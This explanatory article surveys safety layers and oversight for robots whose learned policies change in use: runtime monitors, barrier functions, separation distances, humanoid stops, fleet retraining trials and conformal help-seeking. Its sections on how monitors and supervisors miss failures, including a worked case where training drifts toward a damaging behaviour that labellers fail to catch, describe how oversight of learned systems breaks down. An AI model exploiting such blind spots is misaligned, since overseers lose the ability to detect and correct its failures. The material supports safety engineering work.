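A robot carriage slides along a rail towards a steel post. Its top speed is 1 metre per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop from top speed. There are several ways to keep it from hitting the post.

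The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers trust. Zheng and colleagues use it as the runtime layer of their design, where the trusted controller only applies the brakes. At each check, a monitor reads the carriage's position and speed and calculates whether the brakes could still stop it in time if the policy kept control until the next check. The monitor lets the policy's command through if they could, and otherwise hands control to the brakes. With 20 checks a second, the carriage can travel 5 centimetres between checks, so the handover has to come at least 30 centimetres from the post.

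The proof concerns only the monitor and the brakes, so the engineers don't need to repeat it when an update changes the policy's software. But an update can invalidate the proof. If the new policy has learned to pick up heavier loads, which increase the moving mass by a quarter, the same braking force gives a deceleration of only 1.6 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance grows to 31 centimetres. If the brakes come on 25 centimetres from the post, the carriage hits it at about 0.45 metres per second.

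**Shielding** replaces individual actions instead of taking over completely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) introduced it for reinforcement learning. A shield relies on a simplified model with a short list of states. Suppose two arms share a bin and must never be inside it together, and that an arm can't turn back once it has started to enter. The designer's software first crosses out the state in which both arms are inside. It then repeatedly crosses out any state from which no command is sure to avoid a crossed-out state, such as one arm inside and the other entering, until no such states remain. At runtime, the shield blocks any command that would lead to a crossed-out state. If the policy commands an arm to enter while the other is inside, the arm has to wait, but the policy is free to do anything else with it.

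**Control barrier functions.** These restrict the robot gradually as it gets closer to danger. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For the carriage, with d as its distance from the post, a suitable choice is the room left over after braking:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The layer then allows only commands that satisfy

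dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer picks. This means that h may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left. It therefore can't fall faster than the exponential curve h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe set stays in it, a property that control engineers call forward invariance.

For the carriage moving towards the post, the inequality becomes a limit on the acceleration u:

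u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the carriage is moving at 1 metre per second and α is 1 per second. At 1.25 metres from the post, h is 1 metre and the limit on acceleration is zero, so the carriage may keep its speed but not increase it. At 75 centimetres it has to brake at at least half strength, and at 25 centimetres at full strength. Full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h isn't negative, so at least one command is always allowed. The layer picks the allowed command closest to the policy's command.

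If the designer had used the distance d alone as h, the inequality wouldn't have contained the acceleration, because motors affect distance only through speed. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with a high-order version of the method, which applies the same kind of condition to successive rates of change until the command appears.

**Reachability analysis** computes the boundary between safe and dangerous states, allowing for outside forces that the robot can't control. The software starts with the collision states as the dangerous set and works backwards in time. It adds a state to the set if, whatever command the robot chooses, some permitted disturbance could push the robot into the set. When the set stops growing, every state outside it has at least one safe command. If a disturbance can reduce the carriage's deceleration of 2 by up to 0.4, the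 dangerous zone at top speed extends 31 centimetres from the post instead of 25.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. The carriage has one position and one speed, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so a grid this fine would have 10^24 points. Engineers therefore use approximations or simpler models for most real arms.

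All four methods depend on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings:

| Method | The robot's dynamics | Its sensors | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The trusted controller can recover from every state on the safe side of the boundary | Errors are smaller than the margin in the boundary | The margin is large enough for them |
| Shielding | The model includes every state that could come next | Each reading identifies the right state | They appear in the model as possible moves |
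| Control barrier function | The equations of motion and the braking limit are correct | They measure the state accurately and often | None in the basic version, and a known limit in robust versions |
| Reachability | The equations of motion are correct | They measure the state accurately | They never exceed a stated limit |

### When the safety layer learns too

A fixed limit on disturbances has to cover the worst case, which makes the robot cautious all the time. If the carriage's real disturbances never exceed 0.1, then at top speed it could safely come within 26 centimetres of the post instead of 31. Some researchers therefore let the safety layer learn how large the disturbances are.

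*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, combines reachability analysis with a statistical model of disturbances fitted to data from the robot. As evidence accumulates, the safety layer can relax limits that were stricter than necessary. It also compares the model's predictions with what happens and steps in earlier if they stop agreeing. This check is important because the learned limit only describes the conditions in which the robot gathered its data.

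Pan and colleagues do something similar with control barrier functions, for a small drone in changing wind. A neural network learns the difference between the drone's real motion and a standard model of it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then sets a margin for the network's next error based on its recent errors, giving more weight to the latest. The safety layer chooses a command that satisfies the barrier inequality for every disturbance within that margin. It chooses a command 100 times a second, while the margin updates ten times a second and the network about twice.

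In one simulation by Pan and colleagues, the robot's assigned route was a circle entirely inside a spherical obstacle, so the safety layer had to keep overriding it. Forces pulled the robot towards the obstacle, pushed it away or alternated between the two. Pan and colleagues also flew a 38-gram drone between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second, and report that it kept a safe distance.

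The guarantee is much weaker than that of a fixed layer. In the simulations, the margin only had to contain the true disturbance with a probability of 60%. The method can't make this probability very high, because its formula assigns part of the weight to an infinitely large error, in case the next error is worse than any so far. With n measurements, that part is at least 1/(n + 1). The layer discards its measurements whenever the network updates, so it has about 50 at most. It therefore can't give a finite margin at any confidence above about 98%. A confidence of 99.9999% would require at least a million measurements, or nearly three hours of flying with the same version of the network.

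Each of these probabilities also applies to a single prediction, and a flight involves thousands. A disturbance outside the margin needn't cause a collision, since the drone may not be near an obstacle. So an owner can't tell from the stated confidence how likely the drone is to finish a flight safely. The stricter version of the proof also assumes known limits on how abruptly the disturbance and the drone's path can change. If a load suddenly dropped off, the change could exceed those limits.

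Like the policy that it is supposed to contain, a layer that learns therefore loses some of its evidence with each update.

### A safe distance from people

The steel post stays where it is, but people walk towards robots. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a formula for how far apart the two must be for the robot to stop before they touch. If the person walks towards the robot at speed v_h while the robot moves towards the person at v_r, the distance is

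S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + allowances

T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes come on. T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. This is in effect a simple reachability calculation of how close the person and the robot could get in the worst case.

Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the specification's usual assumption, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in 0.3 seconds at constant deceleration:

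- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it brakes.
- It covers another 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m while braking.

That makes 0.89 metres. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person, and how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

Most of the distance comes from the person walking while the robot reacts and stops, and every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. A faster robot also needs more distance, because it takes longer to stop and the person keeps walking in the meantime. With the same brakes, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 1.92 metres, while one moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.49 metres. A robot can therefore slow down as someone approaches and keep working at a shorter distance.

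The formula does not depend on what the policy has learned. An update may change where the arm goes, how it grips and how often it fails, but the robot will still stop in time if sensing and braking perform as assumed. This also gives a coworker some protection when nobody can predict the robot's next movement.

However, the arm speed used in this calculation must be a true upper limit. Suppose the layer uses the measured speed of 1 metre per second while the policy is speeding the arm up by 3 metres per second every second. By the time the brakes come on, the arm is moving at 1.3 metres per second and the distance needed has risen to about 1.15 metres. A hard limit on the arm's speed prevents this. The walking speed is also an assumption, and the layer would need 1.45 metres for someone running at 3 metres per second.

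### What the distance doesn't cover

The formula protects people from being hit by a moving robot, which is only one of the ways a robot can hurt someone.

The object a robot carries can matter more than how the robot moves. If the layer measures distance from the gripper and the policy has learned to pick up half-metre rods, the end of a rod may be only 39 centimetres from a person when the layer calculates a distance of 89 centimetres. A pan of hot oil can still burn someone after the robot stops, and a sudden stop may spill the oil. Sharp objects are dangerous even when held by a robot weak enough to touch people safely, because they concentrate its force on a small area. A force of 50 newtons spread over a flat pad of 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre. On a blade edge of one square millimetre, the same force produces 5,000 newtons per square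 centimetre.

A robot can also do harm slowly and with nobody near it. Suppose it sets a heavy box down half over the edge of a shelf, and the box falls ten minutes later onto someone walking past. The robot obeyed its distance and speed limits throughout. An engineer could add a rule about how much of each box must rest on the shelf, but the safety layer would then need to measure that, and other mistakes would still have no rule. For example, a robot could put a bottle of the wrong chemical on a workbench without breaking any rule about movement.

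The most direct problem is that the sensor may fail to detect a person, perhaps because they are crouching behind a pallet. The layer then won't slow the robot for them, and their safety depends on what the policy does. *Science of Safe AI* describes the underlying difficulty, which is that a runtime monitor has no independent record of the truth to compare its readings with.

If a detector misses one approach in a thousand, and people approach the robots at a site 200 times a day, it will miss someone about every five days. By the earlier arithmetic, showing that a detector misses fewer than one approach in a million would take about 3 million approaches without a miss, and those approaches would have to include the clothes, postures and lighting of the actual site. If the detector is a learned program, the proof about the brakes establishes safety only to the extent that these trials show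 the detector works.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power to most robot arms is safe because brakes hold the joints in place. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting its power can create a new danger. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore is quoted in Mint as saying that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics announced in September 2026, is about 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. A robot of that weight walking at 1 metre per second has about 65 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, a fall releases about 1,100 joules, or about 18 times as much. Its head could also land about 1.8 metres from its feet, twice the separation distance in the earlier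 example.

Agility ran into this problem with its earlier robots, according to its own account, *Built for the Real World*. By the third generation of Digit, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop, which relies on a person reacting in time. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if communication with it failed. Agility later moved the safety controller on board, where it can intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then removes the power.

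heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the new controller's safety functions meet performance level d. This is a standard grade that allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. The figure applies to the parts of the control system that carry out a safety function, such as an emergency stop. It doesn't mean that the whole robot hurts someone less than once in a million hours, and it doesn't cover a stop that works as designed but leaves the robot off balance.

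Agility didn't consider these measures sufficient. Every Digit it had deployed by then worked behind physical barriers, which keep people away when the robot's movement or stability could put them at risk. A barrier is a very effective safety layer for this purpose because it needs no sensors and its strength doesn't depend on the policy. But the robot has legs and a human shape in large part so that it can work among people, and a barrier prevents that.

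Digit 5 is meant to work without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that when it detects people nearby, it can steer around them, stop or sit down. Sitting makes sense because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall and no longer needs to balance. Türkiye Gazetesi adds that the robot can switch off its motors once it is down, and that it uses lights and sounds to show people what it is about to do.

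In Simplex terms, sitting down is the trusted controller, and it is much more complicated than a brake. The legs, battery, balance sensors and software all have to keep working until the robot is down. Sitting down also takes time: if it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres, so the robot would have to detect people from well beyond that distance. A robot whose knee motor has failed may not be able to sit down.

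The safety layer in Digit 5 also includes a learned part, which uses AI to detect people. It runs on a computing platform that NVIDIA (2026) announced in June as part of a safety system for robots. Agility Robotics says that makers have to measure how often such models fail, and then keep monitoring them in use in case their performance drifts. That is sensible, but the company's statement doesn't include a measured detection rate.

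Experience with the previous model doesn't provide the missing evidence. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that Digit 4 worked more than 65,000 hours at Amazon, Toyota and other companies. Even with no dangerous failures, 65,000 hours would only put the rate below about 46 per million hours. Digit 4 also worked behind barriers and had different legs from the new model.

Other makers have taken different approaches. According to the Mint article, the German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault such as a dead knee joint and, if it can't, to collapse straight down onto itself rather than topple outwards. This could help when the robot can't sit down under control, but the description comes from the company's founder and includes no test results. Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids the problem by mounting its robot's upper body on a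 wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. The low centre of mass keeps the robot upright without power, so an ordinary stop is safe, at least on level ground.

Humanoid makers told the same reporter that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by their robots. That is weak evidence about how safe it is to work next to one, since the machines are only starting to enter workplaces and Agility has kept its own behind barriers.

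ISO 25785-1, a forthcoming standard for robots that have to balance, was in committee review in September 2026, and member countries had not yet voted on it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Mint gives mid-2028 as the expected publication date. Agility plans to give its first customers access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so the robot may be working among people for a year before the standard is published.

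## Trials of robots whose software changed in use

A proof about a safety layer can still hold after an update if the layer and its assumptions stay the same. No similar guarantee covers the robot's ability to do its job, so developers have to measure that again for each new version. Since 2022, several groups have retrained robots on data from the robots' own work and published success rates from before and after. The average rates mostly rise, sometimes by a lot, but they don't show whether an update also made the robot worse at something.

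### Learning from a supervisor's corrections

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, an early system of this kind, in which a person watches the robot constantly. The supervisor takes over with a hand controller when the robot seems about to fail, then returns control to it. Sirius is human-gated, meaning that the person decides when control switches. With this help, every attempt at a task succeeds. Recordings of the attempts are then used to train the next version.

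Training imitates the recorded actions, but some count for more than others. Sirius sorts them into four classes and gives each action the weight

w = (share of training the class should have) / (share of the recordings it has)

Interventions should make up half of the training data, because they show what to do in situations the robot can't handle. The 15 robot actions before each intervention get a weight of zero, because they probably led to the problem. Those actions span about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. The original demonstrations keep the same share they have in the collected data, and the robot's other actions make up the rest.

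If the recordings consist of 10% demonstrations, 15% interventions, 5% actions just before interventions and 70% other robot actions, each intervention action counts 3.3 times, each demonstration action once, and each of the other robot actions 0.57 times.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod. Each test had three rounds of work and retraining. They report success rates 27% higher than the best earlier methods on the real robot and 8% higher in simulation. On the real robot, they tried five saved versions of each policy five times each, then ran 32 trials with the best. The extra trials matter because a version can easily score best over five tries by luck. If all five versions had a true success rate of 70%, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one succeeded on all five tries.

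The supervisor's share of the work also fell over the rounds, a useful measure that later studies often leave out. But each task had only one operator, so part of the fall could come from the operator's growing trust in the robot. The main results don't include a count of unsafe events. They also can't show one skill displacing another, because each policy learned a single task.

### Learning from how attempts turn out

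In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, a policy that learns from its own successes and failures as well as from people. Its training method, RECAP, first trains a value function V, which estimates at each moment how well the attempt will turn out. An action's advantage is how much better things went than V had predicted:

advantage = reward during the action + V(afterwards) − V(before)

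The training software labels high-advantage actions as good and trains the policy to associate the labels with the actions. It also labels human corrections as good, whatever their estimated advantage. When the robot is working, the software always prompts the policy for a good action.

Wang and colleagues say π\*0.6 made substantial gains on individual tasks. They tested their own version of RECAP on eight tasks, and the average score rose from 0.76 to 0.85 with no task's score falling. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, another group's version raised success at charging a phone from 60% to 82.5%, but success at packing a phone fell from 79.2% to 75%. That is five fewer successes in 120 trials, which could be chance. Both groups changed the method, and the second used one round of training instead of several, so these results are weak evidence about π\*0.6. Neither group counted unsafe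 events.

Wang and colleagues' own system, *Learning while Deploying*, appeared in May 2026. Sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy for eight tasks. Four tasks involved restocking groceries, and the other four were making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes. The policy first trained on 652.5 hours of recorded data. The robots then worked for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, while a central computer kept retraining the policy.

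This system also learns to estimate the outcome of an attempt, but it estimates a range of outcomes for each situation instead of a single average. It then steers the policy towards actions that can lead to the better outcomes. This helps when an action succeeds only occasionally but could be made to succeed reliably. On the four long tasks, the system scored 0.91, while a version that learned a single value scored 0.78.

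The computer sent the robots a new version of their software every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour run, a new version typically reached a robot 38 seconds after release. The procedure has no test between training and release, so this is continuous learning. People stood by to take over.

The average score over the eight tasks reached 0.95, up from 0.88 after training on recorded data alone, and no task's score fell between those two versions. But the average combines two kinds of score. For restocking, the score is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, evaluators scored each step, giving half a point for a small flaw or a single retry. A robot that completes seven of eight steps but fails to serve the tea scores 0.875, so the reported 0.89 for tea doesn't mean that the robot served tea 89% of the time.

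Some of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison got worse at individual tasks even as their average scores rose. Training on human corrections raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85, but the tea score fell from 0.64 to 0.60. With the single-value version, four hours of work raised the average from 0.84 to 0.88, but the freezer restocking score fell from 1.00 to 0.92. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so readers can't tell whether these drops are larger than chance would produce. It also doesn't report how often people intervened or whether anything unsafe happened, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety.

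### Ninety-six robots and a table of losses

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, from October 2026, uses more robots but gives each of its five tasks a separate policy. People first demonstrate the task and then correct the robots as they work. In the correction data for phone packing, people were in control for 58.4% of the recorded frames. After that stage, operators only label each attempt as a success or failure, reset the table and watch for danger. The robots then improve as follows:

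1. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for passages that look similar.
3. It trains the policy to imitate successful attempts, with extra weight on those passages.
4. The fleet continues with the new version.

For each policy, the researchers ran 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. The final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials, and training with 96 robots raised success at phone packing from 79.2% to 98.3%. The 98.3% figure reflects two failures in 120 trials, so the true failure rate could still be about 5%. Testing on separate robots was a good decision because robots of the same model can perform very differently. During the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts, while two others failed in most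 of theirs.

The researchers also published results for smaller fleets. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a smaller fleet had less experience to learn from, and several of these updates made the policy worse:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 2 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Phone packing | 4 | 79.2% | 50.8% |
| Phone packing | 8 | 79.2% | 70.8% |
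| Stool assembly | 8 | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Phone packing | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The drops with eight robots are small enough to be chance, but those with two and four robots are not. Training on human corrections from a single robot did far more damage, cutting success at stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7% (2 successes in 120 trials). The researchers suggest that the policy had become too closely fitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

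Small choices in training can also turn a gain into a loss. With 16 robots, the method raised success at phone packing to 86.7%. Without the extra weight on passages related to failures, success fell to 64.2%, well below its starting level, even though the policy learned only from attempts labelled as successes.

The paper reports 30 faults, such as network interruptions and computers running out of memory, on 22 robots during the 96-robot run. It doesn't report the number of unsafe events or how often operators stopped a robot. Because each policy does one task, the results can't show whether learning to pack phones would have made a robot worse at folding shirts.

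### How an update removes a skill

A neural network that learns to make tea can lose the ability to fold shirts, because it uses many of the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for both tasks.

Write θ for the weights and L_old for the policy's error on an old skill. The gradients g_old and g_new are the directions in which changing the weights increases the error on the old and new skills fastest. Training on the new skill moves the weights a small distance η against g_new, so the error on the old skill becomes approximately

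L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new)

The old skill also improves if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but if they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and the error grows. Training without any practice on the old skill does not correct this.

*LIBERO* (2023) is a simulated benchmark for robots that learn one task after another. In its experiments, robots simply trained on each new task in turn learned later tasks better than robots trained with methods designed to preserve old skills, but they retained earlier tasks poorly. A developer who tests only the newest task would therefore tend to choose the simple method, and might not notice that the robot had forgotten earlier tasks.

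Mixing old data into the training reduces forgetting. During the robots' four hours of work, Wang and colleagues drew about half of each training batch from the older recordings and kept fixed the part of the policy that interprets images and instructions. The 96-robot system has less protection against forgetting because it trains on a moving window of recent successes and doesn't carry over the original demonstrations or corrections. This may be one reason updates from small fleets did badly, though the researchers didn't test that.

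Recent successes may also contain few recoveries. Once a robot stops dropping parts, it no longer records recoveries from drops, and the old recordings eventually leave the window. Liu and colleagues found a better rule for limited storage, at least in simulation, which was to discard the attempts with the fewest interventions first. They kept only 500 attempts, about 15% of the data for one task, and the resulting policies performed as well as or better than those trained on all the data.

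An update can also make a robot fail at a job more often without making it worse at any one skill, because the update can change the situations in which the robot uses its skills. Suppose a robot sets a box down correctly 90% of the time and then closes the lid 95% of the time, so 85.5% of jobs succeed. After an update, it sets the box down correctly 99% of the time, but slightly further to the left. From there it closes the lid only 60% of the time, so overall success falls to 59.4%. If a tester starts each lid-closing trial with the box in its old position, both steps will pass.

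### What an average leaves out

Suppose a robot has ten skills and succeeds at each 90% of the time. After an update, nine skills succeed 97% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time. The average has risen to

(9 × 97% + 50%) / 10 = 92.3%

This is an improvement for some owners, but if the tenth skill is putting lids on containers of solvent, the owner would probably prefer the old version.

Weighting the average by how often the robot uses each skill can make the loss even harder to see. If the tenth skill accounts for 1% of jobs, weighting raises the average from 90% to 96.5%. The weighted average correctly predicts how many jobs will succeed, but rare skills have little effect on it, even when their failures are the most dangerous.

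### How much evidence each version gets

Rare dangerous failures are even harder to test for, because each update restarts part of the count of failure-free hours. If 100 robots run day and night and receive an update every week, each version runs for a total of 16,800 hours. If nothing dangerous happens in that time, the failure-free bound from the earlier section is 3/16,800, or about 1.8 dangerous failures per 10,000 hours. A target of one per million hours is roughly 180 times stricter. To demonstrate that rate within a week, the owner would need nearly 18,000 robots.

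With continuous learning, each version is used for even fewer attempts. Outside the lunch break, the 96-robot fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, so a version that lasted ten minutes would be used for about 240. Even if every attempt succeeded, the version's failure rate could still be 1.2%, and by then the robots would be running a newer version.

### When old evidence still counts

Some of the old evidence can remain valid after a software update. Brake tests, for example, still count as long as the new version stays within the assumptions behind those tests.

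Evidence about the policy itself is harder to carry over. Suppose the old and new versions would act identically on all but a share ε of jobs. Their results can differ only on those jobs, so under the same conditions c

|p(new, c) − p(old, c)| ≤ ε

This limit is useful only if ε is very small, and small differences add up over a long job. A phone-packing attempt lasts about 3,500 recorded time steps, and the policy plans 30 steps at a time, so it makes about 117 decisions per attempt. If the new version decides differently one time in a thousand, up to 12% of jobs could turn out differently. That limit is far too loose to support a claim that the failure rate is one in a million.

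Alternatively, an assessor can count old evidence at a discount. Suppose each update reduces the value of all earlier hours to a fraction w. With 16,800 new hours per week, the total settles at

16,800 / (1 − w)

If w is 0.9, the total is 168,000 hours, and a clean record would support an upper bound of about 1.8 dangerous failures per 100,000 hours. Reaching the 3 million hours needed to support a bound of one per million hours requires a w of about 0.994, which means the assessor has to believe that a typical update leaves more than 99% of the old evidence valid. That might be reasonable after a change to one warning light, but it would be very hard to defend for a retrained policy, given that a single round of retraining cut the success rate on stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7%.

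### Checks before and after an update

Developers can use several kinds of checks to find losses before they affect the whole fleet. Each check misses things that another may catch.

**Regression suites** are fixed sets of tests that developers repeat on every new version. For the robot with ten skills, they could run 20 trials per skill and investigate any skill with fewer than 15 successes. This would have about a 98% chance of catching the skill that fell to 50%. A skill still at 90% would trigger an investigation about 1% of the time, which means around six false alarms a year with ten skills and weekly updates. The suite would catch a fall from 90% to 80% only one time in five.

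Developers should compare each version with a fixed earlier one as well as with last week's. Otherwise a skill could lose one point with each weekly update, pass every comparison and be 20 points worse after 20 weeks. The suite should also include whole jobs, to catch problems like the box that ended up too far to the left. The suite will still miss losses that nobody thought to test for.

**Shadow running** sends live sensor readings to the new version while the old one controls the robot, so developers can see what the new version would have done without letting it act. This can reveal strange commands, crashes and slow responses, including in situations missing from the test suite. However, it can't show what would happen if the robot followed the new version's commands. If the new version would have reached left and the old version reaches right, the next camera image shows the result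 of reaching right.

A **staged release** puts the new version in control of a few robots first. Five of the 100 robots, running nonstop for a week, provide 840 hours of operation. A fault that happens once in 100 hours would almost certainly appear in that time, but one that happens once in 10,000 hours would have only an 8% chance of appearing. The trial robots should also work at sites with different products and layouts, because some problems may occur only at certain sites.

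**Rollback** restores an earlier version of the software after something else has detected a problem. It can prevent a repeat of an accident, but developers also need to deal with the bad version's recordings. If those stay in the training data, the robot may learn the same behaviour again in the next update. Rolling back also changes the robot's movements again, when the people around it may have only just got used to the new ones.

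### When nobody notices a failure

All of these checks, and the training itself, depend on someone recognising a failure. In Sirius, a robot action counts as acceptable unless the supervisor intervenes soon afterwards. If the robot bends a part and the supervisor doesn't see it, the actions responsible go into the training data as normal work. In the earlier example, their weight would be 0.57 instead of zero.

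A supervisor who reacts late causes a milder version of the same problem. If the supervisor takes five seconds to step in instead of two, the robot has taken about 37 actions, and only the last 15 get a weight of zero. The other 22 become examples to imitate. Liu and colleagues measured something close to this effect in simulation by treating the actions before interventions as ordinary robot actions, and the resulting policies performed worse on both tasks.

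In the 96-robot system, a wrong label can lead the robots to imitate an entire failed attempt. If 10% of attempts fail and the operators miss a tenth of those failures, about 1.1% of the attempts labelled as successes are really failures. This may do little harm if the errors are random. Some outcomes are also open to dispute. At the Toyota study's 2.3% disagreement rate, about 226 of the 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot run would have disputed labels.

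Failures that operators consistently miss are more dangerous, because training can make them more common. Suppose a robot has a careful way and a rough way of putting a phone in its box, and uses each half the time. Operators label 85% of the careful attempts and 95% of the rough ones as successes. But a fifth of the rough attempts labelled successes leave a scratch that only the customer discovers, so the rough way really succeeds 76% of the time. If each new version uses the two methods in the same proportions as the labelled successes, the odds of it using the rough way are multiplied by 0.95/0.85 with each update. After ten updates, the robot uses the rough way 75% of the time.

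During those updates, the measured success rate rises from 90% to 92.5%, while the real rate falls from 80.5% to about 78%. If the testers judge success the same way as the operators, more trials wouldn't reveal the problem. Opening a sample of boxes later would reveal it, as would tracking customer complaints by software version.

For the same reason, a falling number of interventions may mean that the robot is improving or that the supervisor is noticing fewer mistakes. In the second case, the next version learns from more mistakes even though the record appears to show progress.

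### Measuring robots that keep changing

Nguyen and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey of humanoids that evaluators should follow a robot through its updates instead of testing one fixed version. They propose four measures: adaptation rate, transient cost, forgetting rate and safety-regression rate. The last two would measure lost skills and lost safety separately from average success. Calculating a safety-regression rate requires a record of unsafe events for each version, and neither fleet study published such a record.

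The survey also gives a formula for what a robot should achieve over its lifetime. For each update, it adds up the useful work, then subtracts a penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify the changes and another for losing old abilities. Safety is a separate limit that no amount of useful work can offset. Ordinary skills lack that protection, so a large enough gain on nine skills could justify losing the tenth. Nguyen and colleagues accept some forgetting as necessary when the robot's circumstances keep changing. An owner would therefore need to decide beforehand which skills the robot must never lose.

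Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark designed for humanoids that keep changing, and they say existing systems don't explicitly prevent the loss of safety-critical abilities. They also note that most studies of self-improving systems are about software agents, which have no body. If safety decays over repeated updates in such agents, that is a good reason to check robots for the same problem. But an owner can't use those findings to predict how quickly a robot's safety would decay, or how an update would interact with a worn joint.

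## Robots that call for help: failure detectors and their statistical guarantees

Sirius, the system that learns from a supervisor's corrections, needs someone to watch one robot constantly, because the person decides when to take over. In robot-gated oversight, the robot works alone until its software calculates that it may be about to fail, and then it calls someone. One person can look after many robots this way, but if a robot fails without calling, nobody may be watching. So an owner needs to know how many failures lead to a call and how many calls are unnecessary.

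### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, present KnowNo, a method that attaches a statistical guarantee to these calls. It is for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language and use a large language model to choose the next step. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works like this:

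1. Before release, the engineers collect example situations from the conditions in which the robot will work. This is the calibration set.
2. For each situation, the language model writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A person marks the right option. The example's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high score means the model nearly overlooked the right answer.
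4. The engineers choose a tolerated error rate ε and set a threshold that covers the matching share of the scores.
5. At work, the robot keeps every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

With N examples and a tolerated error rate of ε, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, rounded up and counted from the lowest. With 19 examples and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th lowest score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. For the two bowls, the model might give the plastic one 0.55 and the metal one 0.38, so the robot would keep both options and ask for help. If there were only one bowl and its option got 0.94, the robot would go ahead without asking.

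The guarantee is

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

It comes from conformal prediction, the method that set the safety margin for Pan and colleagues' drone. If the new situation comes from the same conditions as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. The robot drops the right option only if the new score ranks 19th or 20th, which happens 2 times in 20.

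This argument does not require the model's confidences to be accurate, but a poor model makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the robot still reached the target of 85% correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the better model.

The 10% error rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over situations, so the rate from a single small set can be much higher. With 19 examples, about one calibration set in a hundred would give a threshold that keeps the right option less than 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter setting to allow for this. To be 99% sure that their threshold would keep the right option at least 85% of the time, they would have to aim for about 11% errors instead of 15%.

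The guarantee also averages over easy and hard situations. If a tenth of all requests involve metal containers, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet a 90% guarantee.

### What the guarantee rests on

For jobs with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the lowest confidence that the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. Ren and colleagues tested this with an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which the robot didn't know. Over 50 trials, the robot chose the right plan 76% of the time, against a target of 75%. A robot that never asked for help did so 41% of the time. But the robot using KnowNo asked for help in 92% of the trials.

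In an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee applies to the robot's choice of step and doesn't cover errors in carrying it out, such as dropping a bowl.

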